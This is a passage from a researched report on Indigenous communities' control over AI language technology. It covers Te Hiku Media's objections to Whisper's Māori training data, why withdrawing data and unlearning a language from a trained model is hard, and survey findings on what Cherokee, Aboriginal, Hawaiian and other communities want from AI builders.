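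Local systems of this kind would suit a speech recogniser because the community could keep both the recordings and the model weights. If nobody in the community can retrain the model after the researchers leave, the community can still use it but would rely on FLAIR or a similar group to correct errors or add a dialect. Training local staff therefore matters as much as the wording of the contract.

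The Lauleo campaign gathers recordings of Hawaiian speakers for speech technology, much as Kōrero Māori did in New Zealand. According to the UN telecommunications agency ITU, Te Hiku's recording project now includes Hawaiian and Cook Islands Māori as well as te reo Māori, and the recordings will help train models. Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku is Native Hawaiian, and the organisation has also developed a synthetic Hawaiian voice.

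Te Hiku's trustees answer to five iwi in New Zealand and have no more authority over Hawaiian than Google has, though Hawaiian speakers may well trust Te Hiku more than they would a large company. A Hawaiian body would need its own right to refuse a licence, and preferably its own copy of the recordings, in case the two peoples disagreed. The same applies to Cook Islands Māori. *Development of Community-Oriented Text-to-Speech Models*, by James, Coto-Solano and colleagues, describes a synthetic voice they developed for that language in continuing collaboration with the community.

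### How far each refusal reaches

In nearly every case someone can refuse something, but a refusal would have very different effects.

| Project | Who holds the model | Who can refuse | What a refusal stops | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waikato-Maniapoto voice | University of Waikato, while talks continue | The university; later, perhaps, three iwi | Release of the voice | Other synthetic Māori voices |
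| Guarani Mbya assistant | Nobody; the team discarded its translator | Community leaders, who did | This team's tool | Training on published books |
| Nheengatu assistants | IBM and the university built them; the team says speakers own them | FOIRN and the two communities | Workshops, and use in their schools | Other projects with public data |
| Inuktut translators | Microsoft and Google | ITK or the Nunavut government, each for its own help | Official cooperation | The service itself |
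| Sámi language tools | The Tromsø groups | Keepers of the collection and copyright holders | New uses of restricted texts | Training on the open web |

Communities had the most influence where the builder needed something only they could give, such as entry to a school, a particular speaker's voice or texts that were not online, and the least where a company could already find enough text. The minimum amount of text a developer needs therefore matters, and experiments with small datasets can help establish it. Timing also mattered, since Tenondé Porã objected to a prototype, whereas the Inuktut translators are already in public use.

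### Who writes the reports

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who built the systems. Finbow and colleagues evaluated their own project, and Keegan is the main source for every account of the Waikato voice. They have been fairly open about awkward facts, including the discarded translator and the unfinished talks. But there is no comparable account by the leaders of Tenondé Porã, who might give different reasons for refusing. They have little reason to publish one, since their community wants less exposure.

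The accounts also differ on simple points. Te Ao Māori News reported that the Waikato team recorded about ten hours of speech a day, while the IEEE Spectrum article gives a total of 7 hours and 45 minutes of cleaned recordings. The first figure may be the length of the sessions, or a mistake. The difference matters little here, but it is a reason for caution about claims that are harder to check, such as whether a community "supported" a project.

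*Data colonialism and indigenous languages in AI* (2026), an outside review, compares initiatives for Irish, Māori, Guaraní and Inuktitut, including government projects and partnerships with large technology companies. It finds both good practice and projects that repeat colonial patterns, and argues that communities need genuine agency and strict respect for data sovereignty. This broadly fits the cases above, where the presence of a partner was a weak indicator of who controlled the model.

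The review's Guaraní cases come from Paraguay and Bolivia, however, so they do not test the Brazilian team's account of the Guarani Mbya refusal. Its Irish cases are a useful contrast because Irish, though spoken by a minority, is the state's first official language, and an elected national government can negotiate with a company on its behalf. Inuit and Māori have to deal with both the company and the state. The review also starts from a theory of data colonialism, which draws attention to extraction but perhaps away from speakers who are happy with a free translator.

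There are few cases, and they are not typical. Companies that scrape a language from the web without asking have no partnership to report, and communities that turn researchers away at the first meeting usually leave no published record. The literature therefore over-represents projects that both sides agreed to start, and it can't show how often communities refuse or how often builders respect a refusal.

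Most reports also end around the time a tool launches. The Nheengatu classrooms opened in July 2025, and Finbow and colleagues list the equipment and describe their hopes for it, but give no figures on how much students write with the assistant. The Waikato voice has free hosting for a year and no announced plan for hosting after that. The important tests of control come later, when a grant runs out, a researcher changes jobs or a company offers to buy the system. A follow-up visit two or three years after launch would reveal more about how control holds up than another account of the workshops.

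## Technical tests of whether a community can control a model

The leaders of Tenondé Porã could end a translation project because the researchers had not released the model. OpenAI had already released Whisper, the speech recogniser behind the Wardaman system, publishing its weights in September 2022 for anyone to download. The Māori objections that followed show how far anyone can still carry out a community's decision once a model has been released.

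### Whisper and 1,381 hours of Māori

Whisper's 680,000 hours of training audio, collected from the web, included 1,381 hours labelled as te reo Māori. Software assigned the language labels, and some are wrong. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), OpenAI's paper on Whisper, reports that most of the supposed Welsh translation data was English audio that the software had misidentified. Some of the Māori hours may also be in another language, and OpenAI has not published the recordings for anyone to check.

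Te Hiku Media's language technology team responded to Whisper in early 2023 with *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). The team calls a single model that transcribes many languages ground-breaking, but objects to how OpenAI built it. Their main questions, which Willison (2023) quotes, are where developers got their Indigenous data, who gave them access, and who gave them the right to make a derived work and release it openly. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023).

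Te Hiku also experimented with fine-tuning Whisper on Māori and New Zealand English recordings that it holds under its own licence. According to Best of AI's summary, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, the word error rate fell significantly, and the model added punctuation and kept closer to speakers' exact words. The summary does not give the error rates before and after fine-tuning, so it does not show how large the improvement was.

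Te Hiku decided for ethical reasons not to use the improved model in its services. Nobody outside OpenAI knows where the original data came from, and Te Hiku thinks outsiders who build tools for Indigenous languages may harm them. It could refuse the model because it had its own recogniser, which has 120 million weights, compared with 1,550 million in the largest Whisper model. The team working on Wardaman, with six hours of labelled speech, had no recogniser of its own to use instead.

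### A request to remove the language

On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, mmitchell opened a discussion called *Māori language governance & removal*. The first proposal was to work with Māori on how developers may use Māori data. The second was to retrain and re-release every version of Whisper without that data.

Another user, sanchit-gandhi, replied that only OpenAI could do this, because it had released eleven models but not their training data. The user suggested a workaround that relies on how Whisper handles languages. Before Whisper transcribes a recording, it predicts a marker for the language, which steers the rest of the output. Anyone running the model can set the probability of the Māori marker to zero, so that Whisper never predicts it.

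Blocking a language's marker in Whisper does not change the model's weights. Everyone who runs Whisper would have to apply the block voluntarily, and could remove it by deleting a line of code. A missing marker also does little to stop someone from adding a language. Whisper has no marker for Baniwa, for example, so the researchers who fine-tuned it for that language used the Spanish one. The block would be more useful in an API, because the operator could apply it to every customer at once.

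Mahelona joined the discussion to explain that Te Hiku wanted to know what OpenAI's data was, where it came from and how OpenAI had obtained it, and was not asking for access to it. Nobody in the discussion could answer those questions.

Mahelona also asked about FLEURS, a public collection of recorded sentences in about 100 languages. sanchit-gandhi answered that OpenAI had used it only to test Whisper, and that native speakers had recorded the sentences. Te Hiku's language specialists think poorly of the collection. *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, reports hearing only four speakers in the Māori part, two of them with poor pronunciation, and finding beginners' grammar mistakes. The translator had also used *taumaha*, a word for physical or emotional weight, to describe "heavy" traffic.

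Te Hiku made its own test, Te Taumata, from the speech of 37 people, including four native speakers born before 1930. As Te Hiku's speech recogniser got better at transcribing those four, it did worse on the FLEURS benchmark. A developer who relied on FLEURS would have thought the model was getting worse.

Te Hiku keeps Te Taumata private to protect the community's sovereignty, although it does collaborate with others who work on Māori speech recognition. It therefore keeps a kind of control even after the release of Whisper, because outsiders can build a Māori recogniser but lack the best means of judging it. The drawback is that outsiders can't check Te Hiku's own accuracy figures.

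### What other models do with te reo Māori

*Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, a University of Waikato study, reports that some AI models are now highly proficient in te reo Māori. It describes this as a possible milestone for inclusion but also a critical loss of sovereignty. To find out whether Māori could instead run a suitable model themselves, the researchers tested a range of open models, mostly on consumer graphics cards.

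The results were mostly poor. A version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on Māori text, some of it machine-translated, answered that the governments of India and Asia had signed the Treaty of Waitangi. Another model translated questions into English instead of answering them, and several repeated the same syllables until they reached the output limit. Llama 3 did better when the researchers gave it a Māori article to draw on, but it often wrote umlauts where Māori uses macrons.

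These were small models from 2024 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to what a community could run on its own machine today. They do suggest that a few documents and some machine translation were not enough to make a weak model fluent.

Speech recognition can still struggle when speakers mix languages. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026) tested Whisper on interviews containing English, Cantonese, Taishanese and te reo Māori. The best configuration had a word error rate of 12.1%, but some others did not detect switches from English or transcribed the other language poorly. The researchers consider Whisper good enough to produce first drafts for a person to correct.

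### Why withdrawal is hard

Suppose a family withdraws an elder's interview after a developer has trained a model on it. Deleting the file leaves the weights unchanged.

The developer cannot simply subtract the interview's effect. Imagine a model with a single weight, which starts at 0. Each recording moves the weight halfway towards the value that suits that recording best. The elder's interview suits a value of 4, and the next recording suits 10:

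With the interview: 0 → 2 → 6

Without the interview: 0 → 5

The interview moved the weight by 2, but subtracting 2 from 6 gives 4 instead of the correct answer, 5, because the second step depended on where the first one ended. A real model has millions or billions of weights and takes many thousands of such steps.

Retraining without the interview gives the right answer, but someone has to pay for it. Removing Māori from Whisper this way would mean training again on the other 678,619 hours. For large language models the cost is higher still. The Waikato study notes that Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 specialised chips, each priced at $25,000 or more:

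16,000 × $25,000 = $400 million

A company can reuse or rent its chips, so a second training run would cost much less than this, though still far more than most universities or iwi could pay. The Ikema recogniser, a small model, took about ten hours to train on one graphics card, so its developers could retrain it overnight to honour a withdrawal. A promise to retrain on request is therefore realistic for a community's own small recogniser, but much less so for a general model.

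Retraining a model does not change the copies that people have already downloaded. If OpenAI released a new version of Whisper trained without Māori data, the eleven earlier models would still work.

Withdrawal becomes harder still when later models are built on earlier ones. *Text-to-speech on Edge Devices for te reo Māori and ‘Ōlelo Hawaiʻi* (Keith, Leoni and colleagues, 2024) describes how Te Hiku built synthetic voices this way. The team first trained a model on 99 hours of public-domain Spanish, which shares many sounds with Māori, then fine-tuned it on a man's Māori voice, then a woman's, and finally 58 minutes of Hawaiian. A reviewer noticed that some Hawaiian words had the stress in the wrong place, as if they were Māori.

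If one of the Māori speakers withdrew, the Hawaiian voice would still carry that speaker's influence. Te Hiku could remove it by retraining, but this might make the voice worse for Hawaiian speakers, who had no part in the withdrawal. An agreement that allows further fine-tuning should specify what happens to later models when someone withdraws from an earlier one.

### Can a model forget a language?

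Machine unlearning tries to avoid retraining by adjusting the finished weights. One common method, gradient difference, trains the model a little further with two aims at once. It minimises

error on material to keep − error on material to forget

The minus sign means that training pushes up the errors on the unwanted material while holding the others down.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this and two other methods on a whole language. They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, then tried to remove its Korean. The methods appeared to work, because the model became very bad at predicting Korean text. But after a little further training on Korean, it recovered the language much faster than a model trained only on English could learn it, so unlearning had hidden the ability without removing it.

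Distillation, in which a new model learns by imitating an existing one, worked better. The researchers started with random weights and trained the new model to copy the outputs of the one that had "forgotten" Korean. The new model learned English but not Korean, and in some cases it was almost as slow to relearn Korean as a model trained only on English. Another version of the method uses less computing power by partly scrambling the old weights instead of starting afresh. At its strongest setting, it matched full retraining with 60–80% of the computation.

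Even with a saving of 20–40%, a community could not afford to remove Māori from a large model, though a developer might be somewhat more willing to do it. The approach also requires the developer to label only a tiny part of the training data, which would help with web audio, where the language labels are unreliable.

How easily unlearning can be reversed also depends on who has the data. Lee and colleagues needed Korean text to restore Korean, and such text is plentiful. A language would be harder to restore if nearly all its recordings were in a community's archive. Māori has less of this protection because FLEURS and a good deal of Māori text are public.

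Developers can also prepare for removal before they train a model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that reserves some of a model's weights for one subject or language and concentrates what the model learns about it there, so that the developer can remove those weights later. It worked on a small bilingual model even when some of the training text was mislabeled. Developers cannot apply it to an existing model, so a community would have to ask for it before training starts.

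### Related languages and leftover stories

Lee and colleagues' experiment used English and Korean, which are unrelated, so it does not show how removing Māori would affect related languages such as Hawaiian or Cook Islands Māori. Studies of individual neurons, the small units in a model, give some reason to think it could harm them. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) found that related languages share some of the neurons that respond mainly to one language. Indonesian overlapped strongly with Malay, and Haitian Creole with French. Quechua, Haitian Creole and Swahili also overlapped, perhaps because the model was trained on little text in any of them and processed all three with general-purpose neurons.

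In *Language Arithmetics* (2025), switching on the neurons for Romance or Germanic languages improved the model's performance in other languages of the same family. Switching off the neurons for widely used languages made the model fall back on other languages. Removing Māori would therefore probably make a model somewhat worse at related Polynesian languages, but this is a guess based on results for much larger languages. If it is right, one people's decision to withdraw its language could make a model worse for another people that wants to use it.

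A community might want to remove only one restricted story from a model and keep the language. A multilingual model may have the same story in several languages, so removing it in Māori could leave it available in English. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) reports that unlearning in one language mostly leaves the others unaffected, with some spillover between similar languages such as English and French. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested 174 combinations of language and script, and found that unlearning blocked fewer than a fifth of the other routes to the removed information as firmly as the targeted route.

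Unlearning in one language can make a model less useful in another, even if the model does not forget the targeted information in that second language. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) measured how useful models remained after unlearning in English. On a scale where 1 is normal, Mixtral scored 0.97 in English but only 0.13 in Chinese. Magistral, a newer model, scored 0.37 in Chinese. A developer who checked only the English results would have missed the damage in Chinese.

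Unlearning methods designed for several languages at once do better. In *μ²-Bench* (2026), one of them came first in 72 of 84 comparisons on languages that the unlearning had not targeted. In the same tests, one model, Qwen2.5, generally forgot more thoroughly in languages with plenty of training data, which Indigenous languages usually lack. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) warns that someone could recover unlearned content with steering vectors, which shift the model's internal activity.

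There is much less work on speech. *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) describes an attempt to make the smallest Whisper model forget one English speaker. The researchers measured forgetting by how badly the model then transcribed that person's speech. Poor transcription suits someone who wants to avoid automatic transcription, but it is the wrong goal for a family that wants to remove an elder's influence from a public model and still needs transcripts of the elder's tapes.

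*Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (2026) confirms that earlier studies had not shown how to remove a speaker's traces from a speech model while keeping its ability to transcribe that speaker. In such a model, information about who is talking is closely entangled with information about what they say. For now, a contract that promises to "unlearn" an elder's recordings should specify a test, such as whether the recordings' influence returns after brief fine-tuning. Otherwise the developer could fulfill the contract with a model that only appears to have unlearned them.

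### Finding out whether a recording was used

Before a community can ask for removal, it needs to know that a developer used its recordings. The main technique, membership inference, compares the model's errors on the suspect recordings with its errors on similar ones that the developer could not have had. If Whisper made half as many mistakes on an elder's broadcast interviews as on the same elder's unpublished ones, that would suggest OpenAI had trained on the broadcasts. Whisper could also make fewer mistakes on the broadcasts because they were recorded with a better microphone, so the two sets need to match closely in speaker, subject and sound quality.

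Membership inference tests whether a text was in a model's training data. For a single text, it often does little better than guessing on large language models, partly because they are trained on most of their material only a few times. A whole archive is easier to test than one interview because small differences add up across the texts.

Te Hiku would be fairly well placed to try this on Whisper. It has unpublished recordings of native speakers for comparison, and it could use the public weights to measure the model's errors in detail. An API usually returns only the finished text, which reveals less. A community could also plant a few invented sentences in the recordings it publishes and later check whether a model reproduces them. This would only help with recordings it has not published yet, and teachers would need to know which sentences to ignore.

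So far, Te Hiku has learned more from what OpenAI disclosed than from tests for detecting training data. It knows about the 1,381 hours because OpenAI published the figure in a paper. But the total doesn't show which recordings OpenAI used, so Te Hiku cannot tell whether its own broadcasts were among them or whether anyone might have a copyright claim. Requiring developers to list their sources would help most communities more than a better statistical test would.

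### What a community can still control

A community has more options before release. The four below work at different points, and each has a gap.

| Control | What the community can do | How outsiders might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Custody of the weights | Refuse copies, correct the model or retire it | Obtain a leaked copy |
| API access | Refuse customers, limit uses and look for misuse | Train another model on the API's answers |
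| Local deployment | Keep recordings and requests on its own machines | Extract the weights from a device |
| Withholding data | Keep particular recordings out of training | Use other recordings of the language |

Custody of the model's weights is the firmest of these forms of control while it lasts. The University of Waikato can still hand over the Waikato-Maniapoto voice to three iwi because it has not published the model. If it had, the iwi would receive one copy among many. Custody also requires someone to maintain the computer and control who has passwords, so a community may prefer that a trusted organisation hold the weights under a contract.

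An API keeps the weights private, but its answers can also be valuable. Lee and colleagues' distillation experiment shows that a new model can learn a language by imitating another model's outputs. They had access to the full probabilities behind each answer, but an outsider collecting transcripts from an API would have less information. Te Hiku's licence forbids customers from building collections of Māori text from its service, and limiting how much each customer can transcribe would make that rule easier to enforce.

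Local deployment instead protects users' privacy. Keith and colleagues fitted a Māori voice into a file of about 20 megabytes and ran it offline on a speech device for people who cannot talk. It produced speech about twice as fast as a person would say it. As with Te Hiku's Rongo app, users gain privacy, but every device holds a copy of the model. That risk seems acceptable for one disabled speaker, but larger for an app that anyone can install.

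### Half an hour of Baniwa

Withholding recordings is effective only if developers need them. The Baniwa recogniser mentioned earlier needed only about half an hour of speech. *Fine-Tuning Whisper for Automatic Speech Recognition in Baniwa* used 1,373 clips, averaging 1.4 seconds each, from a multimedia dictionary project to fine-tune one of the smaller Whisper models. The model reached its best word error rate, 37.5%, after 200 steps. It did slightly worse after another 100, probably because it had begun to memorise the clips.

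The researchers chose the best version using only about 69 clips, so a single word could change the error rate by roughly a percentage point. Most clips contained one word spoken on request, which is much easier to transcribe than conversation. A Baniwa school could use such a model to check spelling or search a dictionary, but the model would be unlikely to transcribe an elder's story accurately.

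Still, anyone with the same dictionary and a graphics card could build such a model, whether or not they belong to the community. A developer has already built one for te reo Māori, *Whisper Small Maori*, by fine-tuning Whisper on the public FLEURS recordings. It has a word error rate of 30.5%, and its Hugging Face page has only "More information needed" under intended uses and limitations.

The 30.5% figure comes from FLEURS, the collection whose grammar and pronunciation Te Hiku's specialists criticised. Tests on Irish show how far such figures can mislead. *BlasBench* (Raj and Conway, 2026) compared 12 speech recognisers on two sets of Irish recordings, and models fine-tuned on one set had word error rates 33 to 43 percentage points higher on the other. The Māori model could be similarly unreliable when transcribing a Far North elder, and users could not tell from the published score.

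Outsiders' models may also get better at a language without new recordings from the community. Every version of Whisper that Raj and Conway tested had an error rate above 100% on Irish, while a newer open model, omniASR, had error rates of about 31% on one test set and 39% on the other. The poor performance of current models on a language may therefore not protect it from outside developers for long.

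Communities therefore have to consider AI training even when they publish material for other purposes. A dictionary with sound clips is close to an ideal training set for speech recognition, because each clip comes with its correct spelling. A community could put the audio behind a login, which would deter casual copying but also shut out some learners. It could publish the words and keep longer stories in the archive, accepting that outsiders may build a crude recogniser. Or it could publish everything, if it cares more about reaching learners than about who else trains a model.

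## What communities say they want from AI builders

The people whose language an archive holds should decide whether to publish it or restrict access, and researchers have only recently begun to ask them about AI. Summaries often describe their answers as a demand for "data sovereignty", a term that combines four different wishes. People may want to refuse a tool, to decide how others use it, to benefit from it, or to see their language and history represented accurately. A builder can grant one of these and deny the rest. For example, a company may pay an elder well for recordings but publish the resulting voice model without letting the elder's community decide how others use it.

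| Wish | What the builder would have to do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| To refuse | Stop, or never start, when the community says no | Another builder carries on |
| To decide | Let the community settle who uses the model and for what | The community lacks the staff or money to run it |
| To benefit | Make something people need, and share the work and income | The builder keeps the model and changes the terms later |
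| To be represented accurately | Correct mistakes about language, history and culture | The model improves by using material nobody agreed to share |

### Reasons for refusing

At a community celebration on 6 June 2026, members of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina answered a survey about using generative AI to teach Cherokee. *Should AI be used with the Cherokee language?* (Davin, Dornburg and Francis, 2026) reports 91 responses from elders, speakers, learners and other enrolled members. Opponents outnumbered supporters four to one, or about 73 to 18 if everyone took a side.

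The most common written objection was that data centres harm the environment. Others expected companies to profit from the Cherokee text that users typed in, or thought AI would distort the language. One person called it rude to use AI when "real, human speakers exist".

A builder could address several of these objections. One respondent suggested a model that the tribe trains itself and runs on its own small servers. This would deal with the worry about outside companies and use much less power than a commercial chatbot. But no change to the model would satisfy someone who thinks people should learn Cherokee from other people.

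Unfamiliarity does not explain this opposition. Davin and colleagues found the same concerns across age groups and among people with different amounts of experience with generative AI. The leaders of Tenondé Porã, who ended the Guarani Mbya project, had seen the tools at work before they refused them.

For *Relational Futures* (2026), Carlson and Worrell surveyed 36 Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people in Australia online and spoke with 22 in yarning circles, which are group conversations where people share stories and experiences. The study covers AI in everyday life, including welfare and health services, so language technology is only a small part of it. In an article on the findings, *No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility* (2026), they describe limited trust in AI and, in many cases, a clear willingness to refuse it, but add that people were not rejecting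 technology outright. Bledsoe writes in *Been briefed* (2026), a summary of the report, that participants used AI a good deal and saw some promise in it for reviving languages.

Participants were much firmer about the idea of an "AI Elder" that might help people reconnect with their culture or advise on cultural matters. When Carlson and Worrell showed them a picture of one, they wanted to know whom it would speak for and answer to. An elder's authority comes from relationships and obligations within a community, so a more accurate AI Elder would have the same problem. Developers could infer that a community may welcome a tool for searching an elder's recordings even if it rejects a chatbot that talks like the elder.

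The purpose of a tool also matters in the Cherokee survey, where one respondent mentioned that generative AI could help people with communication impairments. A community could keep AI out of its classrooms and still want a synthetic voice for a member who cannot speak, but a survey about teaching would not show that.

### Who should decide

The First Peoples' Cultural Council, which supports First Nations languages in British Columbia, makes some of the strongest demands for control. In June 2026 it published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* with the Endangered Languages Project, a US nonprofit, and Aidan Pine of Canada's National Research Council. They want communities to own both the data and the models entirely, and to decide how anyone uses or distributes synthetic speech. They also want builders to obtain consent throughout a project, including before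 deploying a model, and not to release the model openly unless a community language authority clearly agrees. These demands go further than OCAP and CARE because they also cover model weights and outputs.

The paper's main example is a set of speech synthesis models from Meta. Pine and the two organisations say Meta built models for four Indigenous languages in Canada from Bible recordings it scraped from Faith Comes By Hearing, apparently against the provider's terms. Meta then released the models without the knowledge or permission of the people whose voices it had used.

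The paper ends with ten questions for technology companies. One is how a company checks that the speakers it works with have the authority to share information belonging to their community. Another is what the company does when a community objects to a model it has already released. Nobody can force a company to answer, so the questions are most useful to a community that has not yet shared any data. The paper also advises communities not to rush into partnerships, and to protect online recordings against scraping or restrict access to some of them.

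Cooper, Heldreth and Hutchinson (2024) ask for less in *It's how you do things that matters*. They recommend that researchers recognise Indigenous "(co-)ownership" of datasets and other results, and negotiate control at the start. The optional "co-" could matter a great deal, because a community that co-owns a dataset may have to agree each licence with a university or company. All three worked at Google Research during the study, though they drew their recommendations partly from interviews with 17 researchers from universities and community organisations.

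The Cherokee Nation, in Oklahoma, has a government that can make binding rules. In October 2024 its principal chief, Chuck Hoskin Jr., ordered nine senior officials to review AI and data. *Report of the Artificial Intelligence, Data Sovereignty, and Cybersecurity Task Force*, by Starr, Bunch and colleagues, states that Cherokee law governs Cherokee data and that speakers should guide any use of technology to preserve the language. It also recommends a questionnaire for companies that want to sell AI to the nation. A company would have to explain where its data came from and describe the worst realistic outcome and the controls to prevent it.

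Hoskin signed the resulting policy in August 2025. According to Anadisgoi's *Cherokee Nation signs first AI policy*, fluent speakers must back any AI application that involves the Cherokee language, and a committee can approve, limit or prohibit particular tools. This gives speakers something close to a veto, although its strength depends on which speakers have to agree and how many. The task force's plan for the committee included a chair, a governance manager, stewards and a lawyer, but reserved no seat for a speaker.

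The policy binds the nation's own employees and contractors. It would stop a tribal department from using a chatbot to write Cherokee lessons without speakers' support, but a company with no contract could still train a model on Cherokee text from the web. For that reason, *Relational Futures* (2026) recommends formal decision-making roles for Indigenous people in AI governance and regulation, where they could influence rules that apply to everyone.

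Some people who want Indigenous control of data are wary of the word "ownership". The Māori technologist Amber Craig told an Indigenous technology summit that data should remain in Māori hands (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*). But Craig describes information as a living taonga that people look after rather than own. On this view, a contract should make an iwi the model's kaitiaki, not its owner.

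### Useful tools, with or without AI

All 17 researchers whom Cooper and colleagues interviewed insisted that a language project "must start with a community need". Most said that the communities they worked with mainly wanted to pass on their culture through language. Several asked for better ways to search and label archive recordings. Only some explicitly mentioned negotiating rights of access to data, perhaps because 12 of the 17 were not Indigenous and had less reason to worry about losing it.

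Other interviewees recommended work on Aboriginal English, Australian Kriol and Torres Strait Creole, which many people use to deal with schools, clinics and employers. A developer who starts from a list of endangered languages would probably overlook these three. Yet a speech recogniser that could transcribe a patient's Kriol might help more people in their daily lives than one for a language with two speakers. The two tools serve different needs, and only the community can say which is more urgent.

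Learners tend to ask for practical help. For *Community Voices on Digital Tools for Owens Valley Paiute*, Coleman (2025) surveyed 36 community members and affiliates over two weeks, most of them beginners in this Californian language. Respondents lacked time and materials, and some did not know where to start. They were enthusiastic about games, help with building sentences, self-paced courses and translation tools, but also stressed privacy, cultural oversight and community control.

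Indigenous staff and students at a college in Ontario gave similar answers to a 33-question survey. Six Nations Polytechnic's *Community Grounded Perspectives on AI in Indigenous Language Learning* reports that they wanted more support with pronunciation, and lessons on their phones that fit around family duties. The college also held a focus group for the wider Six Nations community. It concluded that adaptive learning technology, if people used it at all, should only supplement learning within the community.

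Much of this does not require a large model, or any AI. A teacher and a programmer can make a self-paced course or a word game from material the community has already chosen to share, but a machine translator needs a large collection of sentences paired with their translations. A community can therefore ask whether what its learners want requires a model before discussing who will control one. Pine and the two organisations worry that companies exaggerate what AI can do for Indigenous languages, drawing money and attention away from the steady work that keeps people speaking them.

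Even a useful tool can fail to reach its intended users. In *Not always about you*, Liu, Richardson and colleagues (2022) recommend that researchers make concrete plans with speakers for using a tool in documentation and teaching, and ensure that community language workers can use it. By this standard, a recogniser that works only on a university's computer benefits the university rather than the community.

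### Pineapples and Captain Cook

Teachers in Hawaiʻi have to judge AI-generated material about Hawaiian culture before it reaches their pupils. The state requires public schools to teach Hawaiian language and culture, and schools are adopting AI quickly. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), Zhao, Cha and colleagues held four one-hour workshops in March 2025 with 22 educators at two public elementary schools on Oʻahu. The aim was to design auditing tools, which help users check an AI system's output for errors and bias.

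All but one of the educators had used AI, 15 of them in their teaching, and half had come across biased output. One asked ChatGPT to organize *moʻolelo* (traditional stories) for the school year and noticed that it had mixed up two stories about Maui. Others found phrases that no native speaker would write, or Hawaiian words without the ʻokina, the mark for a glottal stop.

The researchers also showed the educators real output from ChatGPT and Gemini. One example was a maths puzzle for ten-year-olds in Honolulu about three children picking pineapples. Leilani picks twice as many as Kai, Malia picks four more than Leilani, and together they pick 28. If Kai picks *k* pineapples:

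k + 2k + (2k + 4) = 28, so k = 4.8

The puzzle has no sensible answer, but the educators objected to its use of pineapples. Plantations played a part in the colonization of Hawaiʻi, and participants said the fruit did not represent them and suggested taro instead. If a developer corrected only the arithmetic, the educators still would not use the puzzle. An account of Captain Cook has the same problem if it gets every date right but leaves out the diseases his crew brought. Word error rates and similar scores cannot detect these problems.

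The educators wanted tools that would flag doubtful output, show whether it reflected a Western or a Native Hawaiian account, and trace the genealogy of its sources. Genealogy is central to Hawaiian practice, so they cared where knowledge came from and who had passed it on. Such a tool would let a teacher reject a bad lesson plan, but it wouldn't let them make the company change its model. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues argue that communities should help decide who audits AI systems and what the audits are for.

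Accurate representation can also conflict with the wish to withhold data. A model that never confuses two stories about Maui must have been trained on them or have a reliable text to consult. *Who decides if and how AI is used?* (Global Voices, 2026) reports that Mayan activists at a workshop in Chiapas, Mexico, in May 2026 asked for genuine representation within AI models, were curious about using AI in basic education, and discussed how Indigenous peoples could make their own decisions about AI. Participants in a forum a year earlier discussed copyright, collective rights and the extraction of ancestral knowledge, according to *Indigenous digital activists in Mexico assert their self-determination* (Global Voices, 2025). A builder that acted only on the request for representation might collect more Mayan text without asking anyone.

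### One language, two Cherokee nations

The Cherokee Nation and the Eastern Band share a language but have separate governments, and they appear to want different things. The Cherokee Nation's language technology staff work with Apple, Google and Microsoft to add Cherokee support to those companies' devices, according to Cherokee Nation's *Cherokee Language Technology*. Paula Starr, who chaired the task force, said in Marketplace's *How tribal governments are exploring AI use and regulation* (2025) that the nation knows it has "to keep pace". Most respondents to the Eastern Band's survey opposed AI even as a teaching aid.

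They may disagree less than this suggests. Device support can mean a keyboard and menus in Cherokee script, which few opponents of generative AI would mind. Hoskin also sets a limit, writing in Anadisgoi's *Ensuring skilled hands have the right tools* that the language is "not a commodity to replicate". A synthetic Cherokee voice would be more difficult. If fluent speakers in Oklahoma approved one, it would also be on phones in North Carolina. The Cherokee Nation could not give approval for the Eastern Band, so the company offering the voice would have to ask both or limit where it was available.

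People within the same community disagree as well. One of Carlson and Worrell's participants complained that AI has no checks and balances, while another wrote, "my biggest concern is that we get left behind". The second participant thought technology would reproduce existing inequalities unless Indigenous people took part in designing and training AI. Speakers at an international forum on Indigenous languages similarly wanted companies to stop treating these languages as niche markets and to recognise language rights as part of digital inclusion, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #73 Indigenous Peoples Languages in a Digital Age*.

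A four-to-one majority is a good reason for the Eastern Band's schools to avoid generative AI, since a school has to choose one policy for all its pupils. It is a weaker reason to stop an adult learner from practising with a chatbot at home. How much one group's choice affects the other also depends on the tool. A private dictation program doesn't affect other speakers, but a chatbot that fills the web with faulty Cherokee affects everyone trying to learn the language.

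### Who answered, and what they had to choose between

These studies are better at showing the range of opinion than at measuring it. Even if Carlson and Worrell had drawn their 36 survey respondents at random, any percentage near the middle would have had a margin of error of about 16 points:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 36) = 0.16

People who volunteer for a survey may also differ from those who don't. Visitors to a Cherokee celebration probably care more about the language than the average member, and people who answer an online survey about digital tools probably like using them. This could explain part of the contrast between the Eastern Band's opposition and the Paiute learners' enthusiasm. The wiki of the June 2026 Sunaŵi workshop on AI and endangered languages lists "earned mistrust" of researchers among the reasons such conversations are difficult, and people who feel that mistrust strongly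 may be less likely to answer a researcher's survey.

Several of the sources report what other people think communities want. Cooper and colleagues interviewed researchers, recruited partly through their own contacts, and acknowledge that none was a Torres Strait Islander. The Hawaiʻi participants were teachers, who did not represent Native Hawaiians as a people. They had seen the pineapple puzzle and the Cook example just before they designed their tools, which may have led them to focus on cultural errors. The First Peoples' Cultural Council is a provincial Crown corporation, and its paper gives the position of language workers and engineers and includes no survey of First Nations members.

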